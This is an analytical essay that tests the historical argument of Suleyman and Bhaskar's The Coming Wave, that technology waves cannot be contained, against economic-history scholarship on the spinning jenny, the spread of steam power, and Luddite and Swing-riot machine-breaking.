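# The Industrial Revolution as an Unstoppable Wave in Suleyman and Bhaskar's The Coming Wave

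## What The Coming Wave says about industrialization and containment

The Industrial Revolution was the shift to mechanized production, factories and coal power that began in Britain in the later eighteenth century and spread abroad. It changed how people made cloth and iron, where they lived, and how fast they and their goods could travel. It met opposition from early on, as workers broke machines and several governments tried to keep industrial techniques from entering or leaving their countries.

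Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar (2023), in *The Coming Wave*, treat industrialization as one episode in a much longer pattern, in which new technologies arrive in waves and spread even though people resist them. They rely heavily on this history to argue that AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones) will be very hard to contain.

Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, later ran Inflection AI, and moved to Microsoft in 2024 to lead its consumer AI business. Bhaskar is a writer and publisher who spent two years as a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind. Suleyman narrates the book in the first person and admits that building AI systems biases his view of how much they matter.

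### How a technology becomes a wave

Suleyman and Bhaskar start their argument from general-purpose technologies, such as steam power or electricity, which find uses across the economy and enable further inventions. They cite a count of only 24 in all of human history, from farming through the factory system to the internet. They think the pace has picked up, with seven in the ten thousand years before 1000 BCE, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the past hundred years. A wave, as they use the term, is the worldwide spread of a generation of technology built on a new general-purpose technology.

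Demand drives the spread of new technology. People want the new product, makers compete to supply it more cheaply and with more features, and the lower price brings in more buyers. Other makers copy the design and often improve it, and larger production runs lower the cost again. The Coming Wave uses the car as an example. Carl Benz patented his in 1886 and had sold only 1,709 by 1900. Henry Ford then offered the Model T for $850, when most cars cost around $2,000, and kept cutting the price. The share of Americans who owned a car rose from 10 percent in 1915 to 59 percent by 1930. Waves of technology also build on one another. Aircraft needed combustion engines, and the mass production of engines needed steel and machine tools.

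Once a technology has spread widely, its makers no longer control what people do with it. Suleyman gives examples in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025), taken from the third chapter. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Early motorists recommended the car as a way to rid the streets of horse dung. Suleyman calls the worst of these surprises "revenge effects", and he thinks they grow with the technology's power and the number of people who can get it. This leads to what he calls the containment problem.

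*The Coming Wave* acknowledges that people resisted new technology. In third-chapter passages reproduced on Principus' page of extracts, *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, it describes people who feared for their livelihoods and families and were prepared to destroy the new machines if necessary. In the book's account, waves look inevitable because demand overwhelms such resistance. The argument depends mainly on this claim. Opponents have to keep a technology out everywhere and indefinitely, because once someone in one place stands to gain from adopting it, rivals have to adopt it too.

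In the first chapter, Suleyman and Bhaskar write that "almost every foundational technology ever invented" follows a "seemingly immutable law" of becoming cheaper and spreading widely. In the second chapter they drop the hedges "almost" and "seemingly" and call mass diffusion technology's inevitable course. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024), an essay from January of that year, repeats the first chapter's sentence almost word for word but changes "almost every" to "every", so a single counterexample would refute it. The first chapter's wording allows a few exceptions, but anyone who relies on it has to explain which technologies are the exceptions and why AI will not be one of them.

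### Steam, looms and railways in the book

The Coming Wave describes industrialization only briefly, though its argument relies heavily on it. In the second chapter, Suleyman and Bhaskar date the first wave of industrialization to around 1770 in Europe, consisting of steam power, mechanized looms, the factory system and canals. Railways, telegraphs and steamships followed in the 1840s, with steel and machine tools a little later. A few decades after that, a second industrial revolution brought the internal combustion engine, chemical engineering, powered flight and electricity. They write that great changes have since taken decades rather than centuries or millennia.

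The same chapter gives prices and sales figures for cars, books, electric light and telephones, but only dates for steam engines and power looms. Its account of industrialization therefore relies on a mechanism drawn from those other technologies, and readers have to assume that steam followed the same curve.

Railways are a stronger example. According to the Principus extracts, promoters of the Liverpool to Manchester line, which opened in 1830, had forecast 250 passengers a day, and after a month 1,200 a day were riding it. A boom in railway shares followed in the 1840s, which The Coming Wave calls possibly the greatest bubble in history. This is good evidence for demand, since the people with most reason to be optimistic guessed low by a factor of nearly five. The book also presents the Railway Regulation Act of 1844, which the young William Gladstone put forward, as a spur to investment.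 But the Act also set terms for the railways at a time when nobody could have stopped them. It obliged companies to run cheap daily trains for third-class passengers and gave the government an option to buy future lines.

Suleyman and Bhaskar follow the industrial precedent only partway on labor. Suleyman recalls telling a room of technology executives about the long history of mechanization displacing workers. Machines first make particular tasks more efficient, then make whole roles redundant, and eventually entire sectors need far fewer people. He grants that new jobs appeared in the past as old ones went, but doubts that they will appear fast enough this time, because AI may be able to do the new jobs too. Suleyman and Bhaskar therefore treat the Industrial Revolution as a reliable guide to how technology spreads, but not to what happens to workers afterwards. These positions are consistent,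 but the reason they give for the difference, that AI substitutes for thinking as well as for muscle, might also help or hinder the spread of AI.

According to Boston's summary of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman holds that technology and the modern state evolved "symbiotically", with trains and engines, like printing and clocks before them, helping to bind nations together. *The Coming Wave* describes a grand bargain in which citizens grant the state a monopoly of force and expect order and public services in return, including the use of new technology with its harms limited. This makes the state the main agent of containment, but technology is also reshaping the state, which is part of the book's reason for pessimism.

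The Coming Wave also discusses failed resistance to technology, though its first chapter mentions the Luddites only in passing. They were English textile workers who destroyed machinery in organized attacks, mainly from 1811 to 1813. According to Murray State University, the most intense period began on 11 March 1811 with an attack on knitting frames in the Nottinghamshire village of Arnold. Suleyman and Bhaskar use "Luddite reaction" as a label for bans, boycotts and moratoriums on new technology. They think such measures are unlikely, because neither states nor companies will unilaterally give up so much power and profit, and dangerous, because societies that stop developing technology tend to collapse. The label groups raids on workshops with government moratoriums, but these are very different instruments, and the failure of one is weak evidence of how the other would fare.

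Rulers are also among the losers. The third chapter includes the Ottoman Empire's attempt to ban the printing press, in a passage reproduced in akos.ma's *notes about the coming wave by mustafa suleyman*. The authors also cite the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that restricted Japan's foreign contacts for more than two centuries, and China's Qianlong emperor, who rejected the manufactured goods a British embassy brought him in 1793.

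### What containment means

In the glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as the "ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". In the third chapter, this includes the power to close a technology down at any stage of development or deployment and, in some circumstances, to stop its spread before it starts. Elsewhere they use the term in a weaker sense. In the Principus extracts, they describe containment as meaningful control, the ability to stop a particular use, change the direction of research, or keep a technology from harmful actors. Later they compare it to a set of guardrails. In the 2024 essay, Suleyman writes that the aim is "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled".

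The worldwide spread of steam power is evidence against containment in the strong sense, but not against guardrails, because a technology can reach every country and still have guardrails.

Suleyman and Bhaskar allow some exceptions, chiefly nuclear weapons. States restrained their spread through a deliberate policy of nonproliferation, helped by the weapons' extreme complexity and expense. But Suleyman points to the thousands of warheads still deployed, the new states that keep trying to build them and a long record of accidents and near misses, and concludes that nuclear weapons are "at best a very partial and uneasy exception". The other exceptions are the moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The refrigerator makers' mistake is thus an example of an unforeseen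 harm that governments later dealt with. Suleyman and Bhaskar value these cases as pointers but deny that any of them amounts to halting a wave of general-purpose technology.

Suleyman and Bhaskar end the first chapter with a deliberate contradiction, that containment looks impossible and yet must be possible. They see a risk of catastrophe if dangerous tools reach everyone, and of a surveillance state if preventing that means watching everybody. They think societies can't refuse the technology, because they need it for problems like climate change and aging populations. AI and synthetic biology are also harder to contain than earlier technologies because they improve very quickly, serve almost any purpose, let small groups do disproportionate damage, and increasingly act without supervision.

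Suleyman and Bhaskar propose ten steps for staying on the narrow path between the two dangers. In a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, they picture the steps as concentric layers, beginning with the technology itself. Engineers would build in safety measures, and auditors would check the systems. Governments would use choke points to gain time. Critics of the technology would help to make it, and companies would change the incentives that now push them to race. Governments would also license and monitor the technology, and countries would agree to international treaties. Technologists would adopt a more cautious culture, and social movements would press for all of these changes. The tenth step is to make the other nine fit together.

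A choke point is a place in a supply chain that every producer has to pass through, so whoever controls it can slow everyone downstream. Suleyman and Bhaskar's example is the export controls on advanced semiconductors, aimed at China, that the United States imposed in October 2022. They also note that a handful of companies dominate large-scale cloud computing. They do not expect such controls to hold forever, but they write that "Buying time in an era of hyper-evolution is invaluable" (quoted in Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*), and they would use that time to test an off switch, build defenses and pass laws.

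Suleyman has continued to use the term "containment" since moving to Microsoft. In an interview with the consultancy Roland Berger, published as *AI and society*, he again offers it as the unified approach he finds missing from the debate, and the excerpt of May 2025 repeats the strong definition from the third chapter unchanged. But his emphasis has changed. On his own site, he now describes Microsoft AI's goal as "Humanist Superintelligence", meaning extremely advanced AI that always works in the service of people. A company with that goal is not trying to hold the wave back. The goal fits the weaker sense of containment well enough, but it fits the strong sense only if the company would be willing to stop.

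### Is the record selected for success?

The historical argument has a logical difficulty because of how it defines a wave. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that general-purpose technologies become waves when they diffuse widely, and that without a vast and nearly uncontrolled global spread there is no wave, just a historical curiosity. By this definition, a technology that somebody stopped can never be a wave. Every wave would have spread widely even in a world where governments had stopped nine promising technologies out of ten.

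Estimating how often useful and contested technologies spread requires a list that someone could have drawn up before the outcomes were known, including the technologies that failed. The count of 24 general-purpose technologies can't be used for this, because people put a technology on such a list only after it has transformed something. Historians may also miss some failures, such as a device that a guild or ministry suppressed in its first workshop.

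Suleyman and Bhaskar have a decent reply, though they would have to make it more explicitly than they do. Their case need not rest on the definition, because they also describe a mechanism, and one can look for wide demand, falling costs and ease of copying before knowing how things turn out. The exceptions fall roughly where one would expect from this mechanism. Nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to build, and they have few customers. The Montreal Protocol covered a narrow group of chemicals. Suleyman and Bhaskar could add that they include the machine-breakers, the Ottomans, the Tokugawa and Qianlong because somebody resisted, which is the right way to pick cases.

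This does keep the argument from being circular, but it is then an ordinary empirical generalization with some weak spots. It rests on a handful of failed refusals rather than a survey, and successful refusals are again the easiest to overlook. Policy also affects how many uses a technology has. Nuclear fission powers cities as well as bombs, and one reason it doesn't have more uses is that states have restricted it for eighty years. If restriction keeps a technology's uses narrow, that narrowness is not a reason to set the case aside.

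The generalization also has no time limit. *The Coming Wave* counts a government as having failed even if it kept a technology out for two hundred years before letting it in. Yet in the third of their ten steps, Suleyman and Bhaskar call even a short delay invaluable. These positions are inconsistent. If delaying AI is worthwhile, then the length of past delays is among the most useful things to learn from the history of industrialization, and the book doesn't discuss it.

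Reviewers have mostly criticized other points. The reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly thinks that the book overstates the threat from AI and synthetic biology, and that Suleyman himself admits its containment options are unrealistic. The second complaint has some basis, since Suleyman does write that containment is not possible in the world as it now is. He would presumably answer that the ten steps are meant to change that world, but he gives few reasons to expect governments and companies to take them. Raspberry Pi magazine's reviewer says that Suleyman starts from the claim that containment never works, and finds his material on bioengineering vague, almost an afterthought. The book allows exceptions, so "never" is too strong, though the 2024 essay can easily be read that way.

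Suleyman takes the word "containment" from the Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan proposed to hold the Soviet Union within its borders. A review reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project observes that nobody is forcing AI on us and that we adopt it willingly for the wealth and solutions it promises. This fits The Coming Wave's own point about demand. A policy of containment would have to restrain the wishes of the people it protects. Much the same was true of cheap cotton cloth, which many people wanted to buy, including people who disliked the mills.

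### Four questions

The claim that industrialization was unstoppable combines several claims that need separate evidence. One is that industrialization had to begin. The argument from demand gives this claim little support, because demand can spread a machine only after somebody has built one worth buying. Britain's coal, wages and inventors might have been necessary, or they might have been one lucky combination among several. Either possibility is consistent with everything Suleyman and Bhaskar say about diffusion.

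Within a country that was already industrializing, the people trying to halt the process were mostly workers facing employers, and the outcome depended heavily on which side the state took. Stopping the spread from one country to another presents a separate difficulty, because a government that refuses a technology at home cannot control what its rivals do with it and may later face their cheaper goods or better-armed ships.

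The last question is whether people could change the course and terms of industrialization, including which machines were introduced and how fast, who bore the losses, and what hours and rules people worked under. Steam-driven factories could have reached every continent on terms quite different from the ones workers got. Most of what Suleyman now means by containment concerns this question, and we can learn almost nothing about it from the fact that the technology spread.

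## Why industrialization began in Britain and how steam spread

People wanted cheap cloth long before anyone had a good machine for making it. In the middle of the eighteenth century, spinners in Bengal made about 85 million pounds of cotton yarn a year by hand, compared with several million in Britain and France. James Hargreaves, an illiterate weaver in Lancashire, built the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s, and by 1788 Britain reportedly had about 20,000 of them. Historians disagree about why this happened in Britain at that time. Their explanations also bear on whether it had to happen at all, a question that the argument from demand in *The Coming Wave* leaves open.

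### Allen's jenny calculation

The economic historian Robert Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, attributes industrialization's start in Britain to wages that were high compared with the cost of capital. A machine that replaced labor could therefore be profitable in Britain but not elsewhere, so only in Britain did inventors have good reason to develop one. Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* adds cheap energy to the explanation, which extends it to the steam engine and to furnaces that smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal.

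The jenny suits this kind of test because it was so simple. A spinning wheel turned one spindle, while the jenny used a single wheel to turn a row of 12, and soon 24, with a sliding bar that drew out the fibers as the spinner's hand had done. Hargreaves developed it through a few years of tinkering that required no science and that Allen thinks can hardly have cost more than £500. But a jenny cost its buyer about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel seldom cost more than one shilling.

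Would a woman who spun at home have gained by buying a jenny? Allen looks for the rate of return, r, at which her savings over the machine's life just cover its price:

J = Σ (w × ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, where ΔL = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)

J is the price of the jenny, w is a full day's wage, m is the yearly cost of repairs, and t runs over the ten years before the machine wears out or becomes obsolete. ΔL, the days of labor saved each year, depends on the days worked per year (Y, which he sets at 250), the share of a full day that the woman spends spinning (D), and how many times more yarn per hour she makes with the jenny (P).

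In Allen's central case, an English woman spins for 40 percent of a full day, or the equivalent of 100 full days a year. The spinning jenny triples her speed and so saves two-thirds of those days. At her wage of 6¼ pence a day, the saving is worth about 417 pence a year, or 333 after repairs. The jenny cost 840 pence and lasted ten years, which gives a return of 38 percent, compared with about 15 percent on other investments at the time. A French spinner earned 9 sous a day and a jenny cost 2,800 sous, so saving the same number of days left her 320 sous a year after repairs. She would have needed almost nine years to recover the price, a return of 2.5 percent. For India, Allen estimates a return of minus 5.2 percent, though he had no Indian jenny prices and had to infer one from the general cost of capital goods.

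He tried nine combinations of hours and speed. The English return ranged from 12 to 59 percent, while the French return reached 15 percent only once. France's limited use of the jenny seems to fit these results. French officials promoted the machine after an official's son brought one from Lancashire in 1771, yet France had only about 900 jennies in 1790, nearly all in factories with state aid.

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object that Allen holds output fixed, so his spinner buys a machine that triples her speed and then uses it for only 33 days a year. If she keeps working 100 days and sells the extra yarn, the French return rises from 2.5 to 53.5 percent, and the English one to 138.8 percent. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, accepts that their version is more realistic, but says that once he includes carding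 (combing out the raw cotton) and reeling the yarn, the jenny again pays in England and not in France. He may be right, but the result for France has changed twice with the assumptions, so it is weak evidence that France had no use for the machine.

### What spinners earned

Humphries and Schneider challenged Allen's wage evidence in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*. Allen had relied on another historian's estimates of spinners' pay, which were drawn largely from pamphlets by people with a stake in the trade. Humphries and Schneider collected about 2,500 wage observations, mostly from the accounts of merchants, parishes, workhouses and charities. They found that most spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day and that wages did not surge before the spinning jenny appeared. Merchants who needed more yarn could hire underemployed women and children further into the countryside, or buy cheap yarn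 from workhouses.

Allen replied that most of these women worked part-time. He had put full-time earnings at 8 pence a day and assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 percent of full time, which gives 3.2 pence, about what Humphries and Schneider found. He also objected that spinning schools and charity schemes, which supplied much of their evidence on output, were full of slow workers. For new evidence on speed, he used an 1899 American government survey whose investigators had found people who once made goods by hand. The survey implies 1.15 days of work per pound of cotton yarn, close to the one day he had assumed.

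Humphries and Schneider answer in their second article, *Losing the Thread*, that hours are secondary. Merchants paid by the pound, so a slow spinner cost them no more than a fast one, and these piece rates did not rise in a way that explains the invention. They also point out that Allen dropped, without explanation, an earlier figure of 12 pence a day for the early 1770s, which had made spinners' wages appear to peak just as the machines arrived.

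Humphries and Schneider have the stronger argument on timing, since rising wages don't explain why the jenny came in the 1760s. But their figures undermine the jenny calculation less than one might expect. The formula multiplies the daily wage by the days worked, so the result depends on a spinner's yearly earnings, which are 625 pence in the English central case. A woman on 3 pence a day would earn that in about 210 days, so a jenny could still have paid if she had steady work. The French side of the comparison is weaker, because its wage comes from the English traveler Arthur Young, the kind of observer whose figures Humphries and Schneider distrust. They call for a parallel study of what spinners on the Continent actually earned.

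If Allen is broadly right, then given its prices, Britain was very likely to industrialize and needed little luck to be first. But Allen traces those prices to a trade boom produced by Britain's imperial policies, and different wars or treaties could have changed that. He also thinks nobody would have started down the path from the spinning jenny to the great cotton mills without an economy like eighteenth-century Britain's, which implies that industrialization was unlikely anywhere without one.

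### Knowledge, coal and colonies

Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, emphasizes useful knowledge, meaning what people knew about nature and techniques. Earlier inventions often stalled because nobody understood why they worked, so nobody knew how to improve them. In Mokyr's account, the Enlightenment changed this. Encyclopedias, scientific societies and lectures made it easier to find out what others knew, and more people came to expect that knowledge would bring material progress. He calls this the Industrial Enlightenment.

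Allen objects that Hargreaves could not read and did not mix with scientists or gentlemen, though he grants that one exception does not refute the theory. The steam engine fits Mokyr's theory much better, since its inventors built on seventeenth-century experiments with air pressure and vacuums. Books and letters crossed borders easily, so on Mokyr's account, industrialization was fairly likely somewhere in western Europe once this culture had taken hold, but it was less certain which country would lead. The main contingency was whether such a culture would take hold at all.

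Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), gives geography and conquest a larger role. He compares England with the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, and argues that until well into the eighteenth century the two had similar living standards and similarly developed markets. Both were also running short of land for food, fuel and fiber. England had coal close to its industrial districts and to water transport, while China's big deposits lay in the north, far from the delta. English mines also tended to flood, so early steam engines were useful for pumping out water at the one place where fuel cost almost nothing. Land in the Americas, much of it worked by enslaved people, eased Britain's shortage by supplying cotton, sugar and timber.

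Landes (2006), in *Why Europe and the West?*, dismisses "history-as-accident" and credits Europe's freer markets and rulers too weak to suppress innovation. He argues that China's state interfered constantly with private enterprise. Allen's wage comparisons also count against Pomeranz, though less sweepingly, because they put English wages well above Asian ones before industrialization began.

By the thirteenth century China had a power-driven machine for spinning hemp, about 500 years before the jenny. Nobody adapted it to cotton, and it fell out of use. Landes blames Chinese institutions and values, while Allen thinks people had sound economic reasons to keep spinning by hand. Under either explanation, a working spinning machine did not start a wave in China, even though the country was large and had plenty of demand for cloth.

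### A race run once

In *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1977), Nicholas Crafts argues that historians cannot answer "Why was England first?" by comparing England with France, finding some English advantage and calling it the cause. The Industrial Revolution happened only once. If invention is partly a matter of chance, the country with the worse odds will sometimes industrialize first, and we cannot infer the odds from a single result. His analogy is Walsall, a minor football club that once knocked the much stronger Arsenal out of the FA Cup without anyone concluding that Walsall had the better team.

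France did not look like an obvious loser either. According to figures Crafts cites, income per head grew by 27 percent in France and 29 percent in Britain between 1700 and 1780. France granted more patents than Britain in the first half of the century, and French inventors came close to inventing the spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. Early luck could then lead to further success, since one decisive invention makes the next more likely. Britain's big lead in 1790 is therefore poor evidence of how likely that lead was in 1740.

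W. W. Rostow, known for his theory that economies grow in stages, answered Crafts in 1978 with a comment, *No Random Walk*. In an earlier book, which Crafts quotes, Rostow had argued that Britain stood out for the scale of its inventive effort and the number of entrepreneurs who put the results to use. This is a serious reply to the football analogy, because a strong team can lose a cup tie but rarely finishes a season below a weak one. If the British made many more attempts than the French, across several industries, luck explains less of the outcome. But the patents and near misses make it doubtful that the gap in effort was so wide before the spinning jenny.

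Who made the decisive inventions first is a separate question from whether anyone would have made them, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Britain had a 4 percent chance of making them in any given year and France had a 2 percent chance. France would come first about a third of the time, and the chance that neither country made them within a century would be well under 1 percent. If both annual chances were a tenth as large, France would still come first about a third of the time, but the chance that neither country made them within a century would be slightly over 50 percent.

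Whether Britain had to be first is a separate question from whether industrialization had to happen at all. Crafts allows that in 1700 the inventions may have been almost certain to arrive somewhere by 1800. Rostow also expected that another country would soon have industrialized if Britain had not. Allen comes close to the opposite view, that Britain was sure to be first and everything else depended on Britain. In his model, a French jenny of the 1750s would have been a curiosity, like the steam tractor that the French government financed and nobody could use at a profit. The disputed rate of return on the jenny in France therefore matters a good deal. At 2.5 percent, a French inventor could not have started the Industrial Revolution by beating Hargreaves to the jenny, but at 53.5 percent he might have.

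### How fast steam spread

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, about when the book's first industrial wave begins. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives these figures for the horsepower installed in Britain, together with the yearly cost of one steam horsepower in the money of the time:

| Year | Steam | Water | Wind | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
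|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | £4.0 (in 1910) |

The costs are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, except the 1760 figure, which is for an engine at a mine.

Steam power took about sixty years after Watt's patent to match water power, which was itself still growing. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any. In the United States, steam did not overtake water until the 1860s. Steam spread slowly because the early engines burned too much coal. Work that took 30 pounds of coal before Watt took 12.5 pounds with his engine, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth.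 High-pressure steam became economical early in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, but in textile mills only after a better boiler appeared in the 1840s.

The Coming Wave argues that falling prices bring in more buyers. This is a good explanation for the growth of steam power from 1830 to 1870, when its cost fell by about 60 percent and horsepower rose almost thirteenfold. But it is a poor explanation for the previous thirty years, when horsepower more than quadrupled while the cost stayed the same.

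Crafts also estimates how much steam added to the growth of output per worker, combining the effect of giving each worker more steam equipment with the savings from cheaper and better steam power. The contribution was 0.01 percentage points a year from 1760 to 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830. It then rose to 0.20, peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, and fell back to 0.21. Railways account for most of the contribution between 1830 and 1870. The abstract of the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

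These estimates leave out spillovers, such as any gains from moving factories closer together, but Crafts thinks those were negligible before 1850. He also cites earlier research which found that inventors first developed all the major advances in textile machinery for power sources other than steam. The early cotton industry could therefore mechanize without steam. Engines, looms and factories were separate technologies that spread at different speeds, not a single wave.

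### Why mill owners left the rivers

Andreas Malm argues in *Fossil Capital* (2016) that cotton masters switched from water to steam largely to gain control over labor. In his account, water was still plentiful, and usually cheaper than steam, when the industry switched in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. But good streams often ran through sparsely populated valleys, where a mill owner had to build cottages, bring in workers and hope that they stayed, because he could not easily replace them. With a steam engine, he could set up in a town full of people looking for work. When Parliament began to limit working hours, water mills could also no longer make up for dry weeks with very long days. Stephen Marglin, whom Humphries and Schneider cite, had made a related argument in the 1970s, that employers built factories to control their workers.

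Critics answer that Malm has described ordinary business reasons. A town offered repair shops, suppliers and customers as well as workers, and the best water sites near Manchester were limited. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, make a similar point about the United States, where water power was cheap and abundant but tied factories to places with the right terrain and climate. Steam also became much cheaper after 1830, when most of the growth came.

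The national figures partly support Malm, since steam spread before 1830 without getting cheaper and water power kept expanding until at least 1870. But they don't establish what happened in the Lancashire valleys, and the two explanations overlap, because an obedient and replaceable workforce is also a cheaper one. Malm's explanation implies that the outcome depended partly on law and bargaining power. With different factory laws, or shared reservoirs to even out the flow, many mills might have stayed on the rivers for longer, though they would still have been mechanized.

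### Slow is not the same as stoppable

Steam spread slowly because for decades it was not worth the cost to most users, so its slow start doesn't show that people could have stopped it. Its eventual success is also weak evidence that determined opposition would have failed, since hardly anyone was trying to keep it out of Britain as a whole. The law could restrict steam for a time, as Watt's patent let its owners decide who was allowed to build the best engine in the country until 1800.

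Steam's slow start left a long period in which controlling it would have been practical. In 1800 Britain had 35,000 steam horsepower in large, conspicuous machines, and a government that wanted to license them could have found most of them. It had little reason to, because steam had so little effect on the economy. By 1870 the reasons for control were plain, but the railways and much of industry depended on steam, and getting rid of it would have been ruinous.

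Newer technologies may allow less time to adjust. Crafts notes that information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, suggests that if computing is a better guide than steam, AI's economic effects may also arrive sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies. The spinning jenny may then be a closer comparison than the steam engine. Jennies spread from one workshop to a total of about 20,000 machines in little more than twenty years, fast enough for spinners to see their living disappear, and some attacked the machines.

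## Whether workers could stop or change mechanization

In 1767 a crowd in Lancashire dismantled James Hargreaves' first spinning jenny, and two years later another crowd destroyed more of his machines. In 1779 rioters around Blackburn broke the large jennies but spared those with 24 spindles or fewer, which could also be used outside factories. After that, cotton spinners mostly stopped attacking machines. Acemoglu and Johnson explain in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that cheap yarn had created enough weaving work for displaced spinners to become weavers. Workers in several other trades had no alternative as good when machines threatened their jobs, and they resisted for longer.

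### The Luddites

The Luddites came from three main trades. In and around Nottinghamshire, framework knitters made stockings on hand-worked frames, which most of them rented. In Yorkshire, croppers finished woolen cloth with heavy hand shears, a job the shearing frame could do with less skilled labor. In Lancashire, cotton weavers competed with steam-powered looms.

Workers had tried legal means first. Woolen workers appealed to a Tudor statute against gig mills, machines that raised the nap of cloth, but in 1809 Parliament repealed what remained of the trade's protective laws. A bill for a minimum wage for cotton weavers failed in the House of Commons in 1808. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to organize for higher pay. The knitters still had a charter from Charles II, which they believed allowed only properly shaped stockings and permitted the destruction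 of frames that made "spurious articles".

According to Adrian Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, Nottinghamshire knitters had long used wide frames for other goods without dispute. They objected when hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, used these frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a flat piece of cloth and sewn together. Cut-ups took less skill, so hosiers could give the work to barely trained apprentices, and piece rates were already falling. War had also closed export markets, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor.

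Early in 1811, knitters broke into workshops in the village of Arnold and removed a part from the frames they objected to, which stopped the frames without lasting damage. The hosiers would not compromise. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd smashed fifty frames at Arnold. Two weeks later, a public meeting of hosiers condemned the attacks but recommended that the trade pay the old prices for properly made stockings. This truce seems to have lasted through the summer. The attacks resumed in November, as trade worsened and more hosiers used wide frames. A letter from "Genaral Lud" to a hosier set out the knitters' demands, insisting on "full fashion full price".

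Jeff Horn (2005) writes in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* that the Midlands Luddites made at least 100 attacks and destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames before the movement there died down in February 1812. By then croppers in Yorkshire were attacking shearing frames, and that spring crowds in Lancashire targeted steam looms. A reference article from EBSCO says that George Mellor, a cropper, led about a hundred men against William Cartwright's fortified mill at Rawfolds on 11 April. The attack failed, and later that month Mellor and others ambushed and killed another manufacturer, William Horsfall.

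The government sent 12,000 troops to the disturbed counties, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsula in 1808. Early in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. The knitters' leader, Gravener Henson, lobbied for a bill against abuses in the hosiery trade, but the House of Lords rejected it. In January 1813 a special court at York sent 17 men to the gallows, according to The National Archives. Horn puts the number of Luddites hanged in 1812 and 1813 at more than thirty.

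The Luddites won some concessions, though they didn't last long. Knitters got higher wages and a stop to cut-ups, and some Yorkshire owners gave up their shearing frames in 1812.

### What the machine-breakers wanted

Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called much machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages, had no strike funds and could not easily stop others from taking their work. But the hosiers owned most of the frames, so breaking one hurt its owner and kept strikebreakers from using it. In 1814 Nottingham's town clerk thought frame-breaking was perhaps the knitters' most effective way to coerce these firms. Hobsbawm distinguishes this tactic from attacks on machines that workers wanted to get rid of, and argues that even those attacks were selective. Coal miners, who rioted readily, did not object to new methods that left their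 position intact. Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, similarly finds that protesters mostly opposed the effects of machinery on labor, not innovation itself.

Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) defends the Luddites as skilled people who knew their machines well and objected to owners using them to cut pay and avoid the rules of the trade. It compares them to workers who now face large technology companies. Merchant's description fits Nottinghamshire very well but Yorkshire less well, because the croppers there wanted the shearing frames gone. But E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) describes proposals to introduce the cloth-finishing machines gradually, or to tax the cloth they finished and spend the money on displaced men. These proposals would have changed the terms of mechanization without stopping it, but they failed.

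### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm laborers had more lasting success against the threshing machine. Beating grain from the husk with a flail supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread across 45 counties under the name of an imaginary Captain Swing, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the rising, and courts passed 252 death sentences, of which only 19 were carried out.

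In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines helped cause the riots. They located the machines through farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

This comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, and places with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type, which did not itself affect laborers' willingness to riot. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. They also had fewer riots in 1830, though soil had made no difference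 to unrest in earlier decades. From these differences, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

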